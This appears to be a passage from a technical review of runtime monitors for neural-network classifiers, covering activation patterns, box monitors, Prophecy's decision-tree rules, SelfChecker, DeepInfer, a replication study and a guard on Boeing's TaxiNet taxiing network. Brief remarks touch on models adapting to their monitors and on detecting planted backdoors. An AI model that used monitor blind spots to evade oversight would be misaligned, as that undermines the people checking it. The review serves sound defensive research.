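The second network recognised 43 kinds of German traffic sign, but Cheng and colleagues built a monitor only for the stop sign, using a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. Exact matching worked badly even with so few neurons, flagging 32.92% of images. At γ = 3 the monitor flagged 4.58%, and the network was wrong on 54.54% of those. These percentages match 6 errors among 11 alarms in a test of 240 images, so the 54.54% figure is probably based on very few cases. The published error rate covers all 43 signs, so it can't be used to work out what share of errors the monitor caught.

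Cheng and colleagues also suggest tracking how often the monitor flags unseen patterns. If these become frequent, the inputs have probably drifted away from the training data, and the developers may need to update the network.

### What an alarm proves

Cheng and colleagues claim a "sure guarantee" that an alarm is always genuine. An alarm on an input that the network assigns to class c proves that no correctly classified training image of class c had a pattern within γ positions of the input's pattern, because otherwise the set would contain the input's pattern. Unlike a statistical estimate of accuracy, this guarantee holds even when new inputs look nothing like the training data. Cheng and colleagues expect this to make the monitor easier to certify for self-driving cars, since test data will very probably differ from what a car encounters on the road.

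The guarantee applies only to the pattern, so an alarm doesn't mean the network's answer is wrong. At γ = 2, the network had read the digit correctly in 41 of the 60 alarms. A new pattern also doesn't have to come from a new mechanism, because two neurons that were each often on during training may come on together for the first time. Whether this counts as a departure depends on how much of the computation is considered part of the "route".

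The absence of a warning proves nothing about the network's reasoning. The monitor may have accepted a pattern that no training image ever produced, only because the stored set was widened. Even an exact match doesn't show how strongly each neuron was on or what happened in other layers. Suppose the pump's network has one more layer, with a single neuron C that is on if A or B is on, and the monitor covers only C. C is on whenever the network stops the pump, so the monitor raises no warning in any of the four rows with the button pressed.

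Late layers may be especially prone to this. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) presents a monitor for the same kind of layer, which assumes that the layer's activations are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. This property is useful for detecting a new kind of object. But the more closely it holds, the less one can learn from a late layer about which of several routes led to a familiar answer, even if the model has not adapted to its monitor.

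A monitor can also give the opposite guarantee, that certain inputs will never raise an alarm. If a neuron's value is close to the threshold, a slight change in the light can switch it on or off and so cause a false alarm. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, met this problem on a laboratory race track, where a network picked out points for a vehicle to steer towards. For each training image, Cheng calculated how far the value of every monitored neuron could move if the input values changed by up to a small amount Δ. If a neuron could end up either on or off, the monitor accepts both, so it can't raise an alarm on any input within Δ of a training image.

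On the track this cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%, and the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before. With a camera that takes 30 images a second, a 0.125% rate would still produce a false alarm about every 27 seconds. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms rarely raised any alarm.

### Boxes instead of bits

An on-off pattern is the same whether a neuron's activation is 0.1 or 50. Cheng's 2020 paper also describes monitors that give each neuron two bits, enough to distinguish four activation levels. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* points out that Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning. The neighbouring levels 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are two levels apart, differ in only one.

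For each class, Henzinger and colleagues instead record the lowest and highest activation of every neuron in the layer across the correctly classified training images. These limits form a box with one dimension per neuron. The monitor raises an alarm if any neuron's activation falls outside its range.

A single box drawn around all the training activations tends to contain a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with two neurons and five training inputs. Three of the inputs produce the activations (0.1, 0.5), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.1, 1.0), and the other two produce (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). One box around all five runs from 0.1 to 1.0 on the first neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 on the second. An input at (0.9, 0.9) would fall inside it, although no training input is close to that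 point.

Henzinger and colleagues deal with this by sorting the activations into groups of nearby points and drawing a box around each group. In the example, the box around the first three points runs from 0.1 to 0.2 in the first dimension and from 0.5 to 1.0 in the second. The box around the other two runs from 0.6 to 1.0 and from 0.2 to 0.3. The input at (0.9, 0.9) is outside both. An input passes if it is inside any box for its predicted class, and if the monitor covers several layers, it must pass at every one.

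Boxes also require much less time and memory than decision diagrams. Building them for four layers of a digit network took 8 seconds, compared with 48 seconds for a decision diagram over one layer. With 84 neurons, the decision diagram exceeded a laptop's 8 GB of memory.

To test the boxes, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on only some of the classes in datasets of digits, pictures of clothing, small photographs and traffic signs, then tested them on all of the classes. A network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 has to give a wrong answer when it gets a 7, and the monitor should reject that answer. The obvious alternative, rejecting answers that the network gives with low confidence, did poorly when the network had been trained on few classes, because networks often give confident answers to new kinds of image too.

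False alarms depended on the amount of training data. With five known digits, enlarging every box by about 9% eliminated them. The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the ranges to settle, so Henzinger and colleagues used larger groups and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

They also prove a stronger guarantee for boxes that have "converged", which means that no further image of a known class would enlarge them. In that case, an alarm shows that the input doesn't belong to the predicted class. To imitate convergence, they added the test images of the known classes when building the boxes. This necessarily removed the false alarms, because an image used to build a box always falls inside it. The monitor often detected new classes about as well as before. Outside an experiment, nobody can check for convergence, because it depends on every image that might ever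 arrive.

When an input is inside a box, Henzinger and colleagues conclude that the network processed it "in a usual way". Their own discussion doesn't support a conclusion this strong, because they acknowledge that an input inside a box may belong to a different class from the inputs that produced the box. They suggest running another detector in parallel.

To measure how much empty space the boxes contain, Wu and colleagues divide the single large box into a grid, with as many divisions along each neuron's range as there are training inputs, and count the cells that the smaller boxes touch. In the example, they touch 7 of the 25 cells, or 28%. The grid is the "resolution" in the paper's title, and engineers can use it to decide how finely to group the activations.

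Wu and colleagues also build boxes from the training images that the network got wrong. If a new input falls only in boxes built from correct answers, the monitor accepts it. If it falls in boxes of both kinds, the monitor returns "uncertain". Otherwise, the monitor rejects it. A large number of uncertain verdicts means either that the boxes are too large or that the layer doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Prophecy* (2025) also extracts rules from both right and wrong answers.

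One experiment used 480 of these monitors on a digit network, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve ways of grouping, and tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. Few digits raised an alarm, but when the groups were large, many clothing pictures didn't either. A network can therefore label a shirt as a digit while the activations in its late layers stay within the range for that digit.

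Smaller groups caught many more of the clothing pictures, but at the extreme each box contains a single training image and the monitor has only memorised the data. The best layer to monitor was the output layer for the digit network, but usually the fourth from last for a network trained on clothing. Wu and colleagues know of no general way to predict which layer will work best.

### Graded boxes and recent tests

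Researchers had trouble comparing the box monitor with other detectors because it gives only a yes or a no. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for tuning and comparing monitors, and uses it to rank 19 of them by AUROC on a digit network. The ranking leaves out the box monitor because it has no single threshold to vary. None of the 19 did well on every test. GradNorm was the best at detecting added noise, with an AUROC of 0.89, but scored 0.00 on images with inverted colours, which means it rated practically every inverted image as more normal than the ordinary ones.

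Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, turned the boxes into a graded score. For an input x and a class k:

score(x, k) = the smallest number of monitored values of x that lie outside a box, over all the boxes for class k

A score of 0 means that the input is inside a box, and a score of 12 means that at least 12 values are out of range whichever box one chooses. In a second version, the final score is an average over all classes, weighted by the probability P(k | x) that the network gives to each:

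weighted score(x) = Σₖ P(k | x) · score(x, k)

They tested both on networks that classify photographs, using unfamiliar images that were either very different from the training data (such as textures and landscapes) or similar to it (photographs of other objects). CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and ImageNet-1K has 1,000.

| Network's training data | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, predicted class only | AUROC, weighted | Normal images flagged when the weighted score catches 95% of unfamiliar ones |
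|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | very different | 0.945 | 0.945 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | similar | 0.907 | 0.907 | 34% |
| ImageNet-1K | very different | 0.918 | 0.951 | 22% |
| ImageNet-1K | similar | 0.755 | 0.786 | 66% |

These results are competitive, though SCALE, a method that rescales activations, did slightly better on ImageNet-1K (0.965 and 0.814). On two transformers, a newer type of network, the weighted boxes detected similar images better than any other method tested, scoring 0.82 and 0.83. But the last column shows that catching nearly all unfamiliar images also produces many false alarms.

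The weighted version does better on ImageNet-1K, but it loses the unweighted score's guarantee that an alarm means the activations were outside the range recorded for the predicted class. The boxes for other classes contribute to the weighted average, so an input can be inside a box for its predicted class and still get a high score.

Yahiaoui and colleagues also monitored earlier layers, which might detect what late layers miss. For a network with 100 classes, monitoring four convolutional layers along with the last hidden layer raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.90 on images very different from the familiar ones but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.76 on similar images. Early layers respond to features such as edges and textures, which similar photographs share. The researchers tested detection of unfamiliar inputs, so it remains unclear whether earlier layers would help detect an unusual route.

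Wrong answers seem to be harder to catch than unfamiliar images. Dario and colleagues monitored the last layer of the runway detector with a box monitor built only from correct detections. Alone, it caught about a fifth of the network's errors, and about 38% of its alarms were correct. The checks on the aircraft's position and on the image's appearance each caught about as many errors but raised more than twice as many false alarms.

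The box monitor did much worse when Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the images. The network was wrong on 82% of the noisy images. The monitor flagged about 6% of the wrong answers and 46% of the correct ones, so a flagged answer was more likely to be right than wrong. One possible reason is that the monitor checks the activations behind each runway that the network detects. If noise makes the network miss the runway, the monitor has nothing to check and raises no alarm. The check on the image's appearance, which doesn't use the network, rejected all of the noisy images.

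## Rules over inner neurons, and a test against two other monitors

A monitor that stores activation patterns learns only what is normal and treats all the neurons it covers alike. A decision tree trained on labelled examples can pick out the few neurons that matter for a particular question, such as whether the network's answer is right. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) used decision trees to extract rules about a network's inner layers. Its tool, Prophecy, was first built to explain networks and prove facts about them, and the paper mentioned monitors only as a possible future use. The newer version described in *Prophecy* can also run beside a network and check each answer.

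### How Prophecy finds its rules

Every rule has the form

σ(F_l(x)) ⇒ P(F(x))

Here x is an input, F_l(x) is the list of activations it produces at layer l, and F(x) is the network's output. σ is a set of conditions on some of the activations, and P is a property that the output may have. The rule means that whenever the activations meet the conditions, the output has the property. Prophecy builds rules as follows:

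1. It runs a set of inputs through the network and records the activations at the chosen layer, either as numbers or as on and off.
2. It labels each input by the property of interest. The label can be the network's answer, or whether that answer was right. A mixed scheme uses the answer as the label when it is right and the number 1000 for every error.
3. It trains a decision tree to predict the label from the activations. Each question in the tree is about one neuron.
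4. It keeps the paths that end in a "pure" leaf, where all the training inputs have the same label. The conditions along such a path become σ.
5. It tests the rules on new data. Precision is the share of a rule's matches that have the property, and recall is the share of inputs with the property that the rule matches. For a rule about errors, recall is the same as the true-positive rate.
6. It takes the rule with the most support for a given label and tries to prove it with Marabou, a program that searches for counterexamples.

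Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that sorts pairs of numbers (x₁, x₂) into two classes. Neuron N₁ in its first hidden layer is on when x₁ − x₂ is positive, and N₂ is on when x₁ + x₂ is positive.

| x₁ | x₂ | N₁ | N₂ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | on | off | class 1 |
| 1 | −1 | on | off | class 1 |
| 1 | 0 | on | on | class 1 |
| 4 | 3 | on | on | class 2 |
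| 0 | 1 | off | on | class 2 |

Both inputs with N₁ on and N₂ off get class 1, so this path is pure and becomes a rule. The path with both neurons on leads to one input of each class, so Prophecy discards it.

Two examples are weak evidence for a rule, but we can prove this one from the weights. If N₂ is off, it contributes nothing to the later layers, and the score for class 1 is half of x₁ − x₂, while the score for class 2 is the negative of that. Since N₁ is on, x₁ − x₂ is positive, so class 1 always scores higher. The rule therefore holds for every input that matches it, including untested ones.

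### Rules for handwritten digits

*Prophecy* gives three example rules from a network that classifies MNIST digits. The network's last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons.

| Rule for | Conditions | Training images matched | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, read correctly | 15 neurons of the 32 are on or off | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| 5, read correctly | 12 limits on activations in the layer of 10 | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% |
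| any error | 7 limits on activations in the layer of 32 | 54 | 80% | 30% |

Only the error rule would make a useful alarm. The smallest counts that fit its percentages are 15 alarms, 12 of them correct, in a test with 40 errors. It was more than twice as precise as the stored patterns of Cheng and colleagues at γ = 2, and it caught about twice the share of errors. The networks differ, and the error rule is a single example that may be better than most, but it's plausible that learning from errors produces more precise alarms than learning only from correct answers.

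Rules can be narrow. The rule for 2, for example, has 15 conditions and matches fewer than a fifth of the 2s that the network classifies correctly. The rest must match other rules or none.

### What the solver can prove

To prove the rule for 5, Marabou runs one search for each of the other nine digits. Each search looks for an image that meets the rule's conditions but scores higher for that digit than for 5. A search can find such an image, show that none exists, or run out of time. Marabou showed in 15 seconds that none exists for any of the nine digits.

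This proof was probably easy because the rule applies to what is evidently the output layer, where each of the 10 neurons gives the score for one digit. The network picks the digit with the highest score. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and caps each of the other nine scores. Eight of these caps are below 1,800, so those digits can't win. The proof only had to rule out 9, whose score may go up to 2,664. The rule is therefore nearly a restatement of how the network chooses its answer, and it contains little about how the network recognises a 5.

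The rule for 2 applies to the previous layer and was harder to prove. In 20 minutes, Marabou showed that the network wouldn't answer with any digit from 4 to 9, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

Even a complete proof covers only some of the inputs that match a rule. Prophecy takes the training images that support the rule, finds the lowest and highest value of every pixel and every neuron in the layer, and searches only within those ranges. An image with one unusually bright pixel may match the rule but not be covered by the proof. If the search fails, Prophecy narrows the neuron ranges to the values from a single training image, and then does the same for the pixels, which leaves only that one image and makes the proof trivial.

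The 2019 version of the tool could also add conditions to a rule until the proof succeeded. Gopinath and colleagues applied it to a network that advises drones how to turn to avoid a collision. They wanted to prove that the network advises "clear of conflict" throughout a certain range of situations. A direct proof took 31 minutes. A proof using a rule about the fifth hidden layer took 7 minutes, but they first had to specify 48 of that layer's 50 neurons, which made the rule barely shorter than a stored activation pattern.

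Proofs like this can be valuable before anyone deploys a network. They have a more basic limitation in a monitor, because they are about what the network will answer, and the monitor already has the answer. An error monitor has to detect whether that answer is wrong. *Prophecy* acknowledges that Marabou can't prove correctness directly, since nobody knows the right answer for every input in the region. For a network that predicts the noise of an aircraft wing section, the tool instead checks that outputs stay close to the range seen in training. The rules that would be most useful in an error monitor therefore have only statistical support.

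### Voting across layers

At runtime, Prophecy can use one decision tree for each of several layers. Each tree classifies the new input's activations as typical of a right answer or of a wrong one. The verdict is "correct" if most trees indicate a right answer, "incorrect" if most indicate a wrong one, and "uncertain" if there is a tie.

The original program searched a long list of rules for each input. The new one stores the trees and follows one path through each, which cuts checking time for image networks by about 70% on average. Developers have also tried Prophecy's rules on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft.

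### A trial on CLIP

The networks described so far are small, but *Prophecy* also reports a trial on CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. CLIP can classify a picture by choosing the caption that fits it best, and it correctly classified 98% of 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks. The trial used all 97 pictures it got wrong and 400 it got right. Each picture produced 263,168 activations in one layer in the middle of CLIP's image encoder, and Prophecy extracted its rules from these activations in 81 seconds.

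The rule for errors has conditions on only three neurons. It matched 21 of the training pictures, all of them errors. On the test pictures its precision was 36% and its recall 8%. The rule for right answers had a precision of 67% and a recall of 69%.

The tool paper describes these rules as having potential, but they performed no better than chance. Judging by the percentages, the test contained 100 right answers and 49 wrong ones. The error rule matched 4 of the wrong answers (8%) and 7 of the right ones (7%). The rule for right answers matched 69 of the right ones and 34 of the wrong ones, which is 69% of each. A second attempt, with separate labels for cars and trucks, produced two error rules. Together they matched 12 test pictures and identified the right kind of error in 4 of them.

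The likely cause is that Prophecy had more than a quarter of a million activations to choose from and only 348 training pictures. Some combination of three neurons was almost bound to separate 21 errors from all the right answers by coincidence, so the rule looked perfect on the training data. Larger models make this problem worse unless the number of known errors grows too.

### Two competing monitors

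*SelfChecker*, a monitor introduced by Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021), compares a network's inner layers with its final answer. It is based on the finding that the inner layers sometimes contain the right answer before the last layer gets it wrong. For each layer and class, it estimates how densely the training examples fill each region of possible activations by placing a small bell curve on every example and adding up the curves. For a new image, it finds the class with the highest density at each layer and raises an alarm if most layers point to a class other than the network's answer.

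In one example, a network with three convolutional layers misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 1. The activations in the first layer look most like those of a 1, but those in the second and third look like those of a 6. The monitor raises an alarm because two of the three layers don't match the network's answer.

Some layers are more informative than others, so SelfChecker tries every combination of layers on validation data and keeps the best one for each class. Before it raises an alarm, it uses another set of layers to compute a second answer, and cancels the alarm if that answer matches the network's. On pictures of clothing, this step cut one network's false alarms from 323 to 91 while losing only 26 of 402 correct alarms. Across ten combinations of network and image dataset, SelfChecker caught an average of 60.56% of errors and flagged 2.04% of correct answers.

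Its results on simulated driving show again that when errors are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. For one steering network it caught 201 of 203 anomalies, but the published scores imply that it also raised about 400 false alarms, so only about a third of its alarms were real.

In *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024) present DeepInfer, which instead works backwards from the output. It adapts a software verification method for finding the weakest condition on a program's input that guarantees a desired result. DeepInfer requires the output to fall within a chosen interval, calculates what the last layer's input must then satisfy, and repeats this layer by layer until it has a condition on each input feature. A layer's weights generally can't be inverted exactly, so DeepInfer uses a least-squares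 approximation, which makes the conditions estimates rather than guarantees.

The conditions needn't hold for every ordinary input. DeepInfer therefore counts how often the validation data violate them and uses the average as a threshold. If a new input has too many violations, DeepInfer returns the verdict "incorrect". Ahmed and colleagues tested 29 small networks on tables of data about bank customers, loans, house prices and diabetes. They reported a recall of 0.98 for DeepInfer and 0.59 for SelfChecker.

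### The replication study

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to reproduce the results for SelfChecker and DeepInfer, then compared both with Prophecy. Two of Prophecy's developers, including Gopinath, were on the team. The study was the first to use Prophecy to judge a network's answers at runtime.

SelfChecker's published code came with only one network and one dataset, CIFAR-10, and the team got nearly the same results on them as Xiao and colleagues. The team reproduced DeepInfer's results for the eight networks on diabetes and house prices but not for the 21 on bank customers and loans. They found that some scripts left out part of the program and others read precomputed values from a file. They gave up on reproducing DeepInfer's main table of detection rates because they lacked the information to do so reliably. They also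 noticed that, for one diabetes network, one of DeepInfer's tables lists 119 right answers and another lists 119 wrong answers.

DeepInfer and SelfChecker each needed changes to run on the other's kind of data. DeepInfer crashed on images, so the team had it derive conditions on an inner layer instead of on the pixels. SelfChecker crashed on tables until the team adjusted its density estimates. Prophecy ran on both kinds of data. Its setup on the image network took 2 minutes and 4 GB of memory, while SelfChecker's took 32 minutes and about 40 GB.

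To compare the monitors, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of wrong answers that raise an alarm and FN the number that don't. FP is the number of right answers that raise an alarm and TN the number that don't. A perfect monitor scores 1, random alarms score about 0, and a monitor that is always mistaken scores −1. The measure is useful when errors are rare. If a network is right 98% of the time, a monitor that never raises an alarm is also right 98% of the time, but by convention its MCC is 0. For the CLIP error rule, the formula gives

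(4 × 93 − 7 × 45) / √(11 × 49 × 100 × 138) ≈ 0.02

The digit rule with 80% precision and 30% recall would score about 0.49.

On the 29 networks for tabular data, the published averages are 0.31 for Prophecy, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.41 for DeepInfer. On the CIFAR-10 network, Prophecy scored only 0.06. The team suspected that Prophecy had too few errors to learn from, because the network classified nearly all of its training images correctly. When they gave Prophecy equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its score rose to 0.497.

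However, the counts behind these scores don't match the networks' error counts. The CIFAR-10 network got 1,955 test images wrong and 8,045 right, so true positives and false negatives should add up to 1,955. For Prophecy they add up to 1,860, while true positives and true negatives add up to exactly 8,045. The same pattern holds for every network in the tables for Prophecy and DeepInfer. The tables most likely count alarms on right answers as true positives and alarms on wrong answers as false positives. Swapping the two back gives the recalculated scores below.

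| Monitor | Tabular data, published | Tabular data, recalculated | Images, published | Images, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecy | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Prophecy, balanced data | not tested | not tested | 0.497 | 0.47 |
| SelfChecker | 0.33 | unknown | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepInfer | 0.41 | −0.05 | 0.63 | 0.22 |

If this explanation is right, DeepInfer does no better than chance on tabular data, where it had appeared to be the best monitor. On one bank network, for example, it flagged 72% of the wrong answers and 72% of the right ones. SelfChecker's counts for the image network are consistent, so its score there is still valid, and it is by far the highest of the three.

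SelfChecker's average of 0.33 for tabular data probably doesn't measure error detection. Its table lists 538 errors for each of the twelve bank networks, although those networks made between 189 and 538. The counts seem to refer to something other than the networks' mistakes.

Balancing the training data still helps Prophecy after the correction. It raised the share of the image network's errors that Prophecy caught from 10% to 73%. But it also raised the false-positive rate from about 1% to 19%, and the share of alarms that flagged real errors fell from about two thirds to slightly under half.

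Researchers have since applied failure rules to AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) learns a map of the states an agent passes through and raises an alarm if, for example, the agent stays in one state for five steps. With a strict threshold, the monitor caught 11.3% of failures without any false alarms, and with a looser one it caught 85.2%, with 86.4% of alarms correct. High precision can be misleading when most runs fail anyway. On one set of programming tasks, the monitor had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.904 but a lift of 1.02. Lift normally compares an alarm's precision with the overall failure rate, so these alarms were hardly better than random ones. The rules also describe the agent's actions rather than its activations.

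*Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) describes another recent design, which uses a second, small neural network instead of readable rules. This network takes the activations as input and evaluates each image in 15 milliseconds. A person who receives its alarm therefore has no conditions to inspect.

### Does an error rule detect a change of reasoning?

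Gopinath and colleagues compare activation patterns to the paths through an ordinary computer program, where each combination of branches handles some kinds of input. In their account, the network processes inputs with the same pattern in the same way. If errors cluster on a few paths, a rule for errors would identify those paths, and an alarm would mean that the network had taken one of them.

But the tree learns only the distinctions in its labels. The pump's network answered correctly throughout the logs, so a tree trained on right and wrong answers would see only one label. It would return "correct" for every input, including all four with the button pressed. That would be accurate about the answers, since the network makes no mistakes, but the tree would miss every departure.

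Labelling the inputs by the network's answer instead of its correctness would help somewhat. The tree would then predict "stop" if neuron A is on and "run" if it is off. In three of the four rows with the button pressed, A is off and the network stops the pump anyway, so the mismatch would show. In the fourth, A and B are both on, and the tree correctly predicts "stop". The tree doesn't test B because B was off throughout the logs and so couldn't help separate the inputs.

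This is a weakness of trees compared with stored patterns, because a tree assigns every input to some leaf, even if neurons it never checks have strange activations. Discarding the impure leaves creates some gaps, but they occur where the training labels were mixed, not where the network did something new.

The choice of layer also affects what counts as the same path. In the collision-avoidance network, 109,417 inputs matched a single rule about the fifth layer. Gopinath and colleagues looked at the earlier layers for 5,532 of those inputs and found 3,600 different on-off patterns. A monitor that used only the fifth-layer rule would treat all of these inputs as following the same path, while one that used the full patterns would treat nearly every input as following a new path, because on average only one or two inputs shared each pattern. What a person would mean by a change of reasoning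 presumably lies somewhere in between.

Of the three monitors, SelfChecker comes closest to checking how the network reaches its answer, since it compares activations in the inner layers with the final answer. It raises an alarm on the misread 6 because the 6's activations in the later layers are unusual for an image that the network labels 1. DeepInfer uses the weights to set its conditions, but its original version checks only the input at runtime. But even SelfChecker's designers tuned it to find wrong answers. When its second check cancels an alarm on a right answer, the experiment counts that as an improvement. The network may have reached some of those right answers in an odd way, though, and those might be the most interesting cases for a monitor of reasoning.

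Prophecy's method can use labels other than correctness. If a network has a planted backdoor, the tree can learn to separate the backdoor from the network's normal mechanism, and a tool called AntidoteRT uses Prophecy's rules this way.

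## A rule-based guard on an aircraft taxiing network

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that Boeing developed to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It uses images from an onboard camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) added a guard made of rules about TaxiNet's inner neurons. They estimated how much the guard reduces the chance of leaving the taxiway, whereas most tests of monitors only count wrong answers.

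Automatic taxiing is still in development. Boeing (2025) describes tests on a single-engine Cessna with pilots on board, but the announcement doesn't mention TaxiNet or a rule-based guard.

### Rules for bad estimates

A controller steers the aircraft using TaxiNet's two estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture, in a cycle called a closed loop. One bad estimate may do no harm if the next one corrects it, but several errors in the same direction can take the aircraft off the taxiway.

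Under the rules, an estimate is bad if it is off by more than 1 metre or more than 5 degrees. The industrial partner in an earlier study, *Case Study* by Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues, provided these limits. They are strict for this network, whose average errors on 11,108 of Boeing's images were 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees. Prophecy, which learns rules by fitting decision trees to activations, therefore had far more failures to learn from than in the CLIP trial.

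Păsăreanu and colleagues ran Prophecy on a separate set of 5,554 images, using the activations in TaxiNet's last three layers before the output, which have 100, 50 and 10 neurons. One rule has eight conditions on seven neurons. For example, the activation of neuron 85 in the 100-neuron layer must be at or below −0.998. This rule matched 755 images, and TaxiNet's estimate was bad on every one. The guard uses only the rules with the most support.

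If an image matches any of these rules, the system ignores the estimate and reads the camera again. After ten failed readings in a row, it aborts. A real system could instead slow down or call an operator.

Kadron and colleagues had only statistical support for the rules because Marabou, the solver Prophecy normally uses for proofs, couldn't handle TaxiNet's convolutional layers or its type of neuron. On 2,777 new images, their best rules for predicting errors had a precision above 70%.

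They also looked at which parts of the picture most affected the neurons in a rule. For a rule about accurate positions, the ground between the aircraft's nose and the centre line mattered most, as experts expected. For a rule about position errors, a blue line on the ground mattered most in one run of images, and no particular part stood out in another. This suggests that an error rule can sometimes detect when the network is relying on the wrong feature, such as the wrong line, but two runs of images are weak evidence.

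### What the guard rejects

Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed the guard and 1,983 failed. The average error on the images that passed was 1.07 metres and 6.39 degrees, which is better but still above both limits.

For the safety analysis, Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted the estimates into five position classes and three heading classes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) places the position boundaries at 1.6 and 4.8 metres on either side of the line. It counts a heading within 11.67 degrees of the line as straight, and anything beyond that as left or right. With the guard, heading accuracy rose from 69.99% to 76%, and position accuracy from 62.39% to 65.78%.

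Subtracting the heading counts with the guard from those without it gives the images that the guard rejected:

| True heading | Images | Accuracy without guard | Accuracy with guard | Images rejected | Rejected although the class was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 72.7% | 1,497 | 723 |
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 110 | 108 |
| Right | 1,972 | 51.6% | 63.2% | 376 | 9 |
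| All | 11,108 | 70.0% | 76.0% | 1,983 | 840 |

The guard removed 1,143 of the 3,333 heading errors, about a third, along with 11% of the correct headings. About 58% of its alarms were on images whose heading the network had misclassified, compared with 30% if it had rejected images at random. Its Matthews correlation coefficient is 0.28, slightly better than the recalculated scores of about 0.2 for Prophecy in the replication study. The same breakdown isn't possible for position because the published counts with the guard don't add up to 9,125.

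The other 42% of alarms, on images with the correct heading class, aren't necessarily false, because the classes are much coarser than the errors the rules were mined for. If the aircraft points 10 degrees left and the network estimates 10 degrees right, the error is 20 degrees, but both values count as straight. The guard may also have rejected an image with a good heading estimate because the position estimate was wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected images broke the original limits.

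The guard did best on the most dangerous heading mistake. TaxiNet classified 211 images of an aircraft heading right as heading left, an error that can make the controller turn the aircraft further right. The guard rejected 135 of them, or 64%.

### The probability of leaving the taxiway

To assess safety using the image counts, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. TaxiNet was right on 4,748 of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was heading straight, so for that heading the model gives the estimate "straight" with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675, "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. With the guard on, the probabilities are based only on the images that passed it, and are 0.727 for "straight", 0.250 for "left" and 0.023 for "right".

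Simple rules describe the controller and the aircraft's movement. For example, if the aircraft is centred and straight but the heading estimate is "left", the controller usually turns right. The aircraft then moves one position class to the right and is heading right. The next state depends only on the current state and chance, so the model is a Markov chain. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, adds up the probabilities of all paths that take the aircraft more than 8 metres from the line or more than 35 degrees off its heading.

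The quickest way off the taxiway in this model takes three wrong moves. The probabilities below follow from the published models:

| Wrong move | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Turns right when centred and straight | 26.6% | 23.7% |
| Goes straight on when right of centre and heading right | 19.9% | 14.9% |
| Goes straight on again near the right edge | 17.2% | 11.1% |
| All three in a row | 0.91% | 0.39% |

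The matching path off the left side is far less likely, at under 0.01%, because TaxiNet classifies left headings much more accurately. The guard adds only six percentage points of heading accuracy, but it more than halves the chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves, because leaving takes several mistakes in a row and the guard makes each one less likely.

PRISM does the same for longer runs, and took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the guard lowered the probability of breaking either limit. They also calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images. The intervals were narrower with the guard, but the software couldn't calculate them for more than four steps in two hours.

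The comparison is more reliable than the probabilities. The model represents the aircraft's motion crudely, with one wrong turn shifting the aircraft by a whole class of position and heading. It also treats errors in position and heading as independent.

The abort probability also depends on the doubtful assumption that each reading fails with probability 0.179, regardless of where the aircraft is or whether the last reading failed. Under this assumption, the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 1 in 30 million. But consecutive pictures show nearly the same scene, so if one reading fails, the next probably will too. Kadron and colleagues found that images matching their most common rule for heading errors came in runs of up to 65 consecutive frames. A guard with a rule like that would abort early in such a run. The model also keeps the aircraft still while the system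 reads the camera again.

### When the light changes

The analysis assumes that the images TaxiNet receives in use come from the same distribution as the 11,108 test images. Watson and colleagues showed how much this matters by splitting the Boeing images into bright and dark ones. Heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. They also calculated the probability of an error over two stretches of 20 steps, for an aircraft that very probably starts centred and straight. These figures are for TaxiNet without the guard.

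| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 3.0% |
| bright | dark | 32.3% |
| dark | bright | 36.8% |
| dark | dark | 55.1% |
| mixed | mixed | 30.7% |

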